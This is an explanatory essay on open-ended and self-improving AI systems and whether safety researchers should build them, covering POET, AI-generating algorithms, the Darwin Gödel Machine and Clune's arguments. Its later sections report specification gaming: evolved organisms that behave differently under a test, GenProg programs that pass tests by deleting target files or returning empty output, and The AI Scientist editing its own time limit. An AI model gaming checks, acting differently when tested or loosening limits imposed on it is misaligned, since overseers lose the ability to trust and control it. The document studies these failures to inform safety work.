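# Should safety researchers build open-ended AI systems in order to understand and shape them?

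## What is an open-ended AI system, and what does building one involve?

An open-ended AI system is a program that keeps producing new things, such as tasks, designs, code or other AI agents, with no final goal at which it stops. In most AI development, by contrast, designers pick a measure of success, such as the share of images a program labels correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the program until the measure stops improving. The open-ended approach comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software. It is modeled on biological evolution, which began with simple replicators and has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. An early example is Tierra, a program from 1991 in which self-copying code evolves inside a shared computer memory. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes how parasites,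 and then hyperparasites, evolved in Tierra without anyone designing them.

Machine learning researchers have since taken up the idea, and some recent systems rewrite their own code. Several people who build such systems, including Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, argue that AI safety researchers should build them too. Judging that advice requires knowing what the work involves, because open-ended systems range from a cartoon walker on an obstacle course to an AI that designs its own successor.

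### Novel and learnable

People in the field long used "open-ended" loosely, for anything that went on producing interesting results. At Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the term precise by tying it to an observer. A system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which can be game strategies, obstacle courses or scientific papers. The observer watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model that predicts the artifacts still to come. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing only the artifacts up to time t. The system shows novelty if

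$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any later artifact, and somewhere beyond it lies another that the observer would predict even worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here the artifact stays the same, and an observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better. A system is open-ended for an observer when both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student studying physics. Someone who knows only Newton would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, but learning each stage helps the student learn the next.

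The learnability condition is meant to exclude randomness, as the example of a noisy television shows. If the television displays pure static, every frame differs from the last, but the observer soon learns the statistics of static. From then on, no future frame is harder to predict, on average, than any other, so the output isn't novel. If someone instead keeps switching to a new channel with an arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, so the output can still be novel. But it isn't learnable, because past channels carry no information about the next one, and a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it.

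The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an alien with vast aerospace knowledge finds nothing new in them, and a human engineering student finds them new and instructive. This matters for safety because a system stops being open-ended for humans when they can no longer understand what it produces, and by then they can't make informed judgments in supervising it.

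Nobody can check the two conditions over an endless future, so in practice a system can only be called open-ended over some period of time. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month. The Go program AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human players, but only within Go. A language model trained on a fixed body of text does not count, however capable it is, because an observer able to model that text would eventually stop finding the model's output surprising.

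AlphaGo is an unusual open-ended system because it has one fixed aim, to win. It qualifies because the formal conditions don't mention aims. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) follows a stricter usage, in which an open-ended system invents without a fixed objective or a predefined end. The two usages are closer than they appear, because winning never ends AlphaGo's training. Its opponent is a copy of itself, which also improves.

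### One open-ended search, step by step

An open-ended AI system runs an open-ended search, an algorithm that looks for many different useful results rather than one best answer. The search stores earlier results in an archive and uses some of them as starting points for new ones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) at Uber's AI laboratory, describes an example small enough to follow in full. POET is now an old system, but its successors still copy earlier results, alter the copies, test them and keep the useful ones.

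Its world is a two-dimensional obstacle course with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A two-legged walker, which a small neural network controls, earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls; a score of 230 at the far end counts as a solution. POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

1. It copies a course whose walker already scores 200 or more.
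2. It changes the copy slightly, for instance by making the stumps a little taller or the gaps a little wider.
3. It tries a walker on the new course and throws the course away if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Novel courses get priority.
4. It trains every walker on its own course. Each training step tests 512 random variations of the network and shifts the network towards those that scored well.
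5. At intervals it tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET keeps up to 20 active courses and drops the oldest to make room.

POET's results depend heavily on the transfers. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET then produced a child course with small stumps, and the crouching walker kept stumbling on it until, after several hundred rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The crouching walker scored 309 after the same amount of further training. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfers, it solved none of the courses in their hardest class.

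Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still. The comparison somewhat favored POET, because the targets were all courses it had already solved. It shows that some skills are hard to learn by training for them directly, but not that POET can reach a target someone else has picked, which Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee.

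POET's inventions were also narrow. Its mutations changed only a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, so nothing new would be left once walkers could handle every terrain those numbers describe. A language model removes much of that limit because it can mutate a program by rewriting the code. This practice began in 2022 with Evolution through Large Models, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes as the first in a line of systems leading to today's self-modifying agents. Since 2025, language models have routinely performed the mutation step. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a model edits a program from the archive or combines it with another. If the result looks too similar to earlier programs, a second model checks whether it is meaningfully new. The archive in *CODE-SHARP* (2026) holds skills for an agent, stored as short Python programs that define a reward, and the search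 most often rewrites the skills that the agent most often fails at.

Such mutations may vary less than they seem to. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that when a model repeatedly rewrites code, it pulls the code towards the standard forms in its training data, and so narrows the search without being told to.

### Three levels of incentive

POET's designers specified only a reward and a filter, and an upright gait emerged from a detour over stumps. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which the results of such a search can differ from what its designers want. The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind, including the unspoken wish that nobody comes to harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter programs into the search, which in POET are the points for walking and the limits of 50 and 300. If the search produces agents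 that can themselves learn, those agents also have their own incentives, which are whatever they come to pursue. POET's walkers hardly have any, because their networks don't change while they walk.

Biological evolution shows all three levels, and Ecoffet and colleagues examine it as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet human intelligence appeared. Humans in turn act on hunger and sexual desire rather than devoting themselves to reproduction. Those drives served reproduction in our ancestors' environment but no longer reliably do. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

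Rewarding the ideal objective directly tends not to close these gaps when the goal is ambitious. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, explains why with an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. If someone tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero, so the test would give the search no direction. Other measures are worse because they steer the search the wrong way, as forward progress did for the walkers that froze. The designer of an open-ended search therefore rewards something else, guessing which conditions will produce the wanted result among many others. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to writing the rules of an economy. Small changes to such rules can have large effects much later, and evidence is mixed on whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again, so designers have little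 basis for predicting the effects of a given change.

Safety researchers usually treat a gap between what a system rewards and what its agents pursue as a fault, but Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in it. They argue that humans would have discarded love, justice and creativity as waste if they had pursued only reproduction. That is true, but it should not reassure a designer much. Humans naturally approve of the outcome because they judge it by values that the same process gave them. A designer outside the process has no reason to expect that agents which depart from their incentives will do so in a direction the designer likes.

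### AI-generating algorithms and recursive self-improvement

A related idea is the AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which Clune's paper proposed. An AI-GA would itself learn how to produce general AI, instead of relying on engineers to invent the parts and fit them together by hand. The proposal has three pillars: an AI-GA would search for the architecture of its neural networks, learn the learning algorithm those networks use, and generate the environments in which they train. Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three, and counts POET as a first step towards it. An AI-GA would generate environments because a fixed one limits what an agent can learn. For example, a program that only practises Go will not learn to write poetry.

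An AI-GA need not be open-ended. Clune imagines one that tries to pass the Turing test and would halt when it succeeded. An open-ended system also doesn't have to be an AI-GA, since a program could produce new music forever without becoming generally intelligent.

Recursive self-improvement is the older idea that an AI could improve the AI, or the process, that makes the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, when he wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky later specified that the system must get better at making improvements, not just at its tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises that the loop can also run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and automated tests, so it doesn't require one program that rewrites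 itself.

POET is open-ended without being recursive in this sense, because its rules for copying and filtering never change. A system could also get steadily better at improving itself while still optimizing for a single benchmark, which would make it recursive but not open-ended. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded from open-ended improvement by the evaluator, the part that determines what counts as better. Improvement is bounded when the evaluator is fixed and external. It becomes open-ended when the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement and nothing outside the system constrains those changes. Nearly all the surveyed papers describe bounded improvement. Systems such as the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code, combine ideas from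 open-endedness and recursive self-improvement.

### Four things that "building" can mean

Advice to build open-ended AI systems can refer to four different jobs. These differ so much in cost and risk that an argument for one may not support another.

Toy simulations are the open-ended systems that need the least computing power. A run of POET took about ten days on 256 processor cores, which a university group could manage, and its simulated walkers could affect nothing beyond their obstacle courses.

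A bounded search uses the same machinery for one practical purpose. A person supplies the problem and the program that scores the answers, and the search stops when the budget runs out, so its method is more open-ended than its aim. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines four systems of this type over 121 runs of 100 steps each, on problems such as packing circles and competitive programming. The builder can also protect parts of the code from changes. *ShinkaEvolve*, for example, marks the sections that the language model must not edit and rejects any proposal that alters them.

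Building a self-modifying agent on top of an existing model goes further. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separate the model from its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. In *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, the model stays unchanged and the scaffold rewrites itself. The agent starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for reading and changing files, and it may edit any of its own code, including the part that decides what to edit next. It added a lasting memory and a record of its own performance. Its gains in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots helped it improve at grading mathematics. People still set the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to copy. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't yet establish unbounded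 or self-accelerating improvement. They kept the agent, which runs code that no person wrote, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) under human oversight.

A self-improving system at frontier scale would train new models as well as rewrite the code around old ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the problems to work on. Work on such a system takes the computing power of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general models), so safety researchers can seldom do it anywhere else. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe this work only through what the labs decide to publish.

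## Who says safety researchers should build these systems, and why?

The case that safety researchers should build open-ended systems is spread across several texts. None makes it in full, and they differ in what they recommend and to whom. Jeff Clune both proposed AI-generating algorithms and warned about them in a 2019 paper, and he still defends working on them. Researchers at Google DeepMind added a technical argument in 2024.

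### Clune's warning in 2019

Clune judged AI-GA research more dangerous than the usual practice of engineering AI by hand, which he called the manual path. One reason was that AI-GA research could succeed without warning. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to ours. A given amount of computing power might achieve little until someone combined the right ingredients, and that person might realize only afterwards what they had done. In science fiction, a scientist starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find that it has created sentient life. Clune thought this far more conceivable with an AI-GA than on the manual path, though he didn't expect it soon and thought signs of progress would come first.

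He also expected designers to have less control over the values of an AI produced this way. Worse, the setups most likely to succeed might produce the most dangerous values. An AI evolved through violent competition like that in nature might be hateful and deceptive, because those traits had helped it win in its simulated world. Anyone who thought such competition was the fastest route would still have a reason to use it.

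Clune also worried that AI-GAs would be harder to understand than machines built by hand. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," to argue that the manual path is safer. Engineers who assemble a machine piece by piece learn roughly what each piece does, while someone who writes an AI-GA creates only the process that creates the machine, and probably ends up with a very large black box. Clune conceded that this difference might not matter, since even the networks of 2019 were hard to interpret and much larger ones might be inscrutable however people made them. But his point limits what safety researchers can learn by building open-ended systems, because they can learn which rewards and filters tend to produce which behavior and still not know how any particular agent works.

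His remedy was safety research specific to AI-GAs. He wanted AI-GA researchers to stay in constant contact with safety researchers and, ideally, to do safety research themselves. Advising people who already build AI-GAs in this way is different from telling safety researchers to start building them, which adds people to a dangerous project and makes it safer only if they keep doing safety work.

Clune also raised the risk, separate from control, that complex artificial agents might one day feel pain. Evolution caused untold animal suffering in producing human intelligence. He asked whether society should ban research into algorithms that cause such suffering, so that effort goes into AI-GAs that don't. The DeepMind researchers did not address this question in their discussion of risks, and neither did Clune when he returned to the subject in 2026.

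Clune explained why he published the paper even though it would draw attention to a path he considered more dangerous. He believed that technology does more good than harm, but acknowledged that this one could be an exception. He thought society could prepare better if it knew about the path and its risks. He also found it hard to imagine that society would pass up AI-GAs if they were the fastest way to general AI, because he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to. He added that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision after discussing it with him at length.

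Those reasons may justify publishing a warning, but Clune also urged the field to move a substantial amount of its research investment into AI-GAs. He wrote that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs producing general AI first would justify a corresponding share of resources. He acknowledged that this assumes the benefits of getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks of getting it from an AI-GA, and he believed they did. But he left the general question of whether anyone should create such AI to other writers, so his call for investment depends on a judgment that the paper doesn't defend.

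### Safety "in tandem"

Hughes and colleagues argued, on more technical grounds, that researchers must pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem" because the solutions to an open-ended system's safety problems "may well depend on the design of the open-ended system". Michael Dennis was one of the paper's two lead authors, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led DeepMind's open-endedness team, also contributed.

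An open-ended system's design might affect how well people can steer it. The designer of an ordinary learning agent can try to correct it by changing its objective, but many open-ended systems have no well-defined objective and are deliberately unpredictable. What people can adjust instead depends on the system. People might choose which results the search builds on next in one system, while a language model makes that choice in another, so a steering method that relies on human choices would not work there. Hughes and colleagues add that a full solution must follow directions and also bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention. A safety researcher would find it hard to add such a feature to a finished system from outside.

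They treat solutions to these problems as minimum specifications, and believe nobody should try to build a system without them. They also point out that many of the same problems make a system useless. For example, a search through all of mathematics may turn up little but obscure theorems, so a mechanism that steers it towards safe results could also steer it towards interesting ones. This overlap is good for safety, but it weakens the case for having safety researchers build these systems, because builders with no interest in safety would want to fix those problems too. Safety researchers would add most where making a system more useful doesn't also make it safer, as with discoveries that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

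Some failures may be impossible to foresee because they arise from the interaction of people and several AI systems, even when each system is safe on its own. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such failures might be unavoidable but solvable once they appear, and they want systems that become safer with each failure. If they are right, it would help to have safety-minded people present while the systems run. However, learning from failures works only if the early ones are small enough to recover from, and nothing in the argument guarantees that.

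"In tandem" also leaves open who should do what. Hughes and colleagues write of collaboration between safety researchers and open-endedness researchers, which suggests two groups working closely together rather than one group doing both jobs. A position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. The title concerns deployment, so despite the apparent conflict, someone could accept both views by doing the research in tandem and releasing nothing until the safety work has succeeded.

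### Clune's reasons in 2026

By 2026 many people were asking Clune why he worked on self-improving AI despite its risks. He had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that develops it, and he disclosed this at the start of his reply. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, described himself as one of the people who worry about such AI. He had lost sleep over the question, advised governments on AI risks and co-written an article in *Science* that called on humanity to prioritize AI safety. He then gave three reasons for doing the work:

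- **Benefits.** Superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to the planet, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. Clune expects disruption along the way but thinks the good will outweigh the harm.
- **Inevitability.** Humanity will make self-improving AI in any case, so the best thing he can do is work to make it safe and beneficial.
- **Use for safety.** Open-ended algorithms can make AI development safer. He cites tools he and his colleagues have built, such as Rainbow Teaming, that automatically search for failures in frontier models.

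The appeal to benefits is hard to combine with the appeal to inevitability. If humanity will build self-improving AI whatever Clune does, it will also get whatever benefits that AI brings. By joining the work, he can only make those benefits arrive sooner or make a good outcome more likely. Getting them sooner would matter a great deal to people with fatal diseases, but would also leave less time for safety research. Making a good outcome more likely is the better reason to join, and whether joining does that depends entirely on what a person does afterward.

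Clune promises that Recursive will prioritize safety and alignment and will scale up those efforts as needed while the technology grows more powerful. He doesn't name a test result or event that would make the company slow down or stop, so outsiders have little to check the promise against.

### The argument as a set of premises

Together, these texts suggest the following argument:

1. **Knowledge.** People who build open-ended systems find failures that others would miss or find too late.
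2. **Influence.** Builders can set the rules and habits by which the field works.
3. **Tool.** Open-ended methods can make other AI systems safer.
4. **Inevitability.** Someone will build open-ended systems whether or not safety researchers take part.
5. **Spillover.** A safety researcher who joins reduces the danger by more than the resulting speed-up in AI ability adds to it.
6. **Replaceability.** If that researcher declined, nobody else would do the same safety work equally well.
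7. **Alternatives.** The researcher couldn't do as much good in another way, for instance by testing systems that other people build.
8. **Conclusion.** Therefore, some safety researchers should build open-ended systems.

Premises 1 to 4 appear in the texts in some form. Nobody states premises 5 to 7, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Clune's judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks doesn't supply them, because it concerns the technology as a whole, and a safety researcher choosing a job needs to know what difference one more person would make.

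Hughes and colleagues come closest to stating the knowledge premise, since solutions that depend on a system's design are easiest to find for people who know the design. Ecoffet and colleagues support it differently, by proposing to study how well people can control open-ended search in low-stakes systems, before a system becomes powerful enough for the answer to be critical. In one proposed experiment, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies gave similar results, designers could hope to predict what a search will produce. If the results differed widely, a safe result in one run would be little evidence that the next would be safe. The experiment requires running an open-ended system, but it could be a small one that someone else designed. Clune's 2026 essay doesn't use the knowledge premise. The failures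 he mentions are those that his tools find in other companies' models.

The influence premise has the least support. In 2019 Clune hoped that early knowledge of the risks would let people begin organizing to reduce them, and in 2026 he wrote that he wanted to make the technology go as well as possible. He never explains how one builder's good habits would spread to competitors. He wouldn't need to if he only meant to make his own company's systems safe. But if the inevitability premise is true and many groups are going to build self-improving AI, one careful company does little to protect people from the others.

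Clune states the tool premise explicitly. Hughes and colleagues make a broader version of the claim, that humanity will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI. The premise supports less than Clune's use of it suggests. A program that looks for prompts that make a model misbehave runs a bounded search and doesn't need to improve itself. The success of such tools is therefore a reason to build more of them, but only a weak reason to build an AI that designs its successor.

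The premise that open-ended systems are inevitable would remove the main objection to taking part, because a safety researcher who helped to build them wouldn't be introducing a new danger. Clune asserts the premise outright in his 2026 essay, though in 2019 he only doubted that society would pass up AI-GAs if they were the fastest path. Rocktäschel gives it partial support in *Open-Endedness and World Models* (2025), where he held, as he and his co-authors had in 2024, that the pursuit of superhuman AI requires a shift to open-endedness. If so, anyone who builds superhuman AI will build an open-ended system, but it doesn't follow that anyone will build superhuman AI.

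Even if the premise is true and people will build these systems, it does not settle when or how. In 2019 Clune complained that very few scientists worked on AI-GAs and asked for more, which he would not have needed to do if the field had been sure to grow just as fast without him. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Clune* (2025), a podcast interview, he favored regulating the most advanced models, which suggests he believes society can still affect how the technology develops.

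The argument that open-ended systems are inevitable also depends on how replaceable their builders are. If builders are easy to replace, someone will build the systems regardless, but one more builder will change little. The argument works only if builders in general are replaceable and safety-minded builders are not. That could be true if safety-minded builders do work that their replacements would have skipped.

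### Permission, advice and a claim nobody makes

The weakest conclusion is that building open-ended systems is permissible. Much of Clune's 2026 essay defends this view. He explains a personal choice and says he respects people who choose otherwise. This conclusion needs fewer premises than the full argument. If the systems are inevitable and a researcher doesn't make matters worse, the researcher may reasonably take part, even if another job would do more good.

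Clune goes further and writes that "the best and brightest minds, especially those who care about AI safety" should work on the technology. This is in effect the conclusion of the numbered argument, that some safety researchers should build. It is a claim about what the field needs and doesn't imply that any particular researcher has a duty to build. To defend it, Clune would have to show that building is better than the other things those researchers could do, which he doesn't attempt.

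Clune, Hughes and colleagues, and Ecoffet and colleagues don't go so far as to claim that only builders can understand open-ended systems. Feynman's maxim might suggest this, but Clune invoked it in favor of building AI by hand. Ecoffet and colleagues, who include Clune and Joel Lehman, recommend ways to learn about open-ended search without writing any software, such as studying natural evolution and human attempts to redirect it. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process after the fact. But the release of cane toads in Australia did severe ecological damage and did nothing about the problem it was meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest studying how security researchers disclose software flaws responsibly, though they warn that such lessons may not carry over to computer search.

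Kenneth Stanley's career complicates the view that the need to understand open-endedness obliges people to build it. He did as much as anyone to found the field. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) invited researchers to join what they called a grand challenge, mainly because it was profound, neglected and possibly within reach. By 2024 Stanley had stepped back from AI work, in large part because of concern about its risks. According to *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*, a review of a podcast interview, he said he hadn't been sure that his work was something to be proud of. He still believed that superintelligence would be open-ended, that this was "a different kind of danger", and that people on both sides of the debate overlooked it. He tentatively suggested requiring human approval for an AI's big decisions. Stanley thus accepts that the world needs to understand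 open-ended systems, but at least in 2024 he responded by explaining the danger rather than by building them.

### What changed between 2019 and 2026

Clune's claims became firmer between 2019 and 2026. In 2019 he thought AI-GAs were more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he had "high uncertainty". In 2026 Recursive announced that self-improving AI driven by open-ended algorithms would be the fastest path to superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Clune had also found it hard to imagine in 2019 that society would forgo AI-GAs if they proved fastest, but by 2026 he called self-improving AI inevitable without that condition. Technical progress explains some of this change, since agents that rewrite their own code now exist. But the 2026 essay doesn't compare self-improving AI with a safer manual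 path, a comparison that was central to his 2019 warning.

The tone of the people around Clune has also changed. He once asked colleagues to take seemingly fantastical outcomes seriously, which he believed put his reputation at risk. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* that Recursive's chief executive dismissed catastrophe scenarios as science fiction "disguised as research".

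Clune and Rocktäschel now also have a financial interest in the work. Both co-founded Recursive, which investors valued at $4.65 billion in May 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Clune already had commercial ties when he wrote the 2019 paper. He worked at Uber AI Labs, which Uber had formed after buying a start-up he helped lead, according to his Vector Institute staff profile, *Jeff Clune*. But a co-founder usually has more to gain from a company's success than an employee does.

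Clune's financial stake in Recursive doesn't make his argument wrong. He already believed in 2019, seven years before the company launched, that society would probably take the fastest path to general AI, so money from Recursive can't explain why he came to that view. It is at least as likely that he co-founded the company because he held it. His interests hardly matter when other people can check a claim. For example, researchers with no shares in Recursive can run Rainbow Teaming on a model themselves to check whether it finds failures.

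Clune's interests matter more where readers have to trust his judgment, such as when he says that the benefits outweigh the risks or promises that the company will put safety first. They also affect which facts get attention. Safety work can help to sell a company, for instance, and in *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV, one of the company's two lead investors, presents rainbow teaming as an achievement of the founders. A stake in the company also makes it harder to act on a change of mind. Stanley could stop working on AI when he began to doubt that he should be proud of it. If Clune had the same doubts, he would have to explain them to investors and employees who had joined him assuming that the work was something to be proud of.

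## What failures have builders found by running these systems?

Since 2018, builders have published dozens of failures that could support the knowledge premise, the claim that builders find what others would miss or find too late. Most are cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers already know this happens, so another example adds little support. A case is stronger evidence if the builders learned something from running the system that they couldn't have learned from the general idea, such as what form a failure takes, how often it occurs or what prevents it.

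### Digital organisms that played dead

For years, researchers who ran artificial evolution experiments told each other about surprising results but seldom published them. When a program exploits a bug, the experiment looks spoiled, so the researcher fixes the bug instead of reporting it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* to preserve them. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand.

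The story closest to today's safety concerns came from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. He studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster, and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate without this advantage interfering, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

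Copying rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria realized that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy themselves quickly otherwise. He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but rates kept rising, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then outbreed its neighbors. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the running population and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

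Ofria's filter deleted the fast copiers it could detect and left the others to reproduce, so organisms that evaded the test could spread without having any concept of a test. Ofria knew evolution well but didn't expect this, even though the general principle was familiar from biology, where predators also leave behind the prey they fail to notice. The result sounds predictable in retrospect, and Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was after learning of it. The second evasion is better evidence for the knowledge premise than the first, because someone who had only heard about the repeated inputs would probably have recommended varying them, and that fix was not enough.

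Several other failures come from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. A user writes tests, and versions of the software that pass more tests leave more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target text stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and the scoring function gave every program a perfect score when it had nothing to compare. In another project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs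 that stayed under the limit by sleeping forever.

Lehman and colleagues relate such cases to Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, which both say that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to score well on it. A designer who knew these laws would expect trouble from GenProg's tests, but wouldn't learn from them to protect the target files, or that one program could corrupt the scores of all the others. Computer science offers a general reason for such surprises, which is that the results of many programs can't be worked out without running them. This is a reason for somebody to run these systems, though not necessarily the person who built them.

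GenProg is also weak evidence about open-ended systems because it has a fixed target, a program that passes the tests, whereas Ofria's organisms evolved with no target. Many of the collection's best-known stories also involve a fixed target. They show that a strong search can exploit flaws in a weak measure, which a researcher could learn from ordinary optimization.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

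The AI Scientist uses language models to carry out machine learning research. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed it with academic partners and released it in 2024. The system proposes research ideas and stores them in an archive, writes and runs code for experiments, and then writes a paper and reviews it.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports several unwelcome surprises from its program. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the program. In another, it saved nearly a terabyte of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The builders described their containment as "minimal direct sandboxing" and advised other users to contain the program more strictly.

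The extra launches and the full disk were ordinary programming mistakes. The attempt to extend the time limit matters more, because people had imposed that limit on the program. But human programmers often raise a time limit when their code is too slow, and a language model trained on their code could be expected to do the same, so the attempt doesn't show that the program was trying to escape control.

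GenProg's sleeping programs had already got around a limit on computing, but this failure happened more easily. GenProg needed generations of mutation and selection, while a language model could simply write a new limit. The incident happened while the builders were trying to automate research, which makes it better evidence of how such a program behaves in normal use than a staged safety test would be. Security engineers have long kept limits where the restricted program can't change them, and the incident mainly showed that the builders had not done this.

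*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), doesn't mention the episode in the article or its methods section. It lists other failures, such as naive ideas, faulty code, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations, and refers readers to the supplement for a full analysis. (Outsiders had found similar faults; in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), five of twelve ideas never ran because of coding errors.) The article gives the time limits only as settings of 7,200 seconds for each experiment in the original version of the system and one hour for each step of the search in a newer one. The builders did disclose the episode in a preprint with the same title (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which describes it more briefly than they did in 2024 and strongly recommends strict sandboxing.

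The accounts also describe the sandboxing differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, that the episode happened in a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget. The budget matches the 7,200 seconds in *Nature*, but "controlled sandbox" is hard to reconcile with "minimal direct sandboxing". Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, the program had few restrictions of its own but ran on an isolated machine. A safety researcher would want to know which restrictions were in place when the program tried to change one of them, and these descriptions don't make that clear.

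### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) describes a system that goes further than The AI Scientist because it rewrites its own code. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

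It starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a simple editor that can only overwrite whole files. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it changes. Each iteration then follows these steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
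2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to a larger set.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents can't alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping children.

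Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the original agent solved 14.0% and the best descendant 38.0%, but these scores come from 50 tasks that also guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the larger gain on the 50 tasks probably came partly from selecting an agent that happened to suit them.

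To find out which parts of the system mattered, they also ran versions that lacked one of them:

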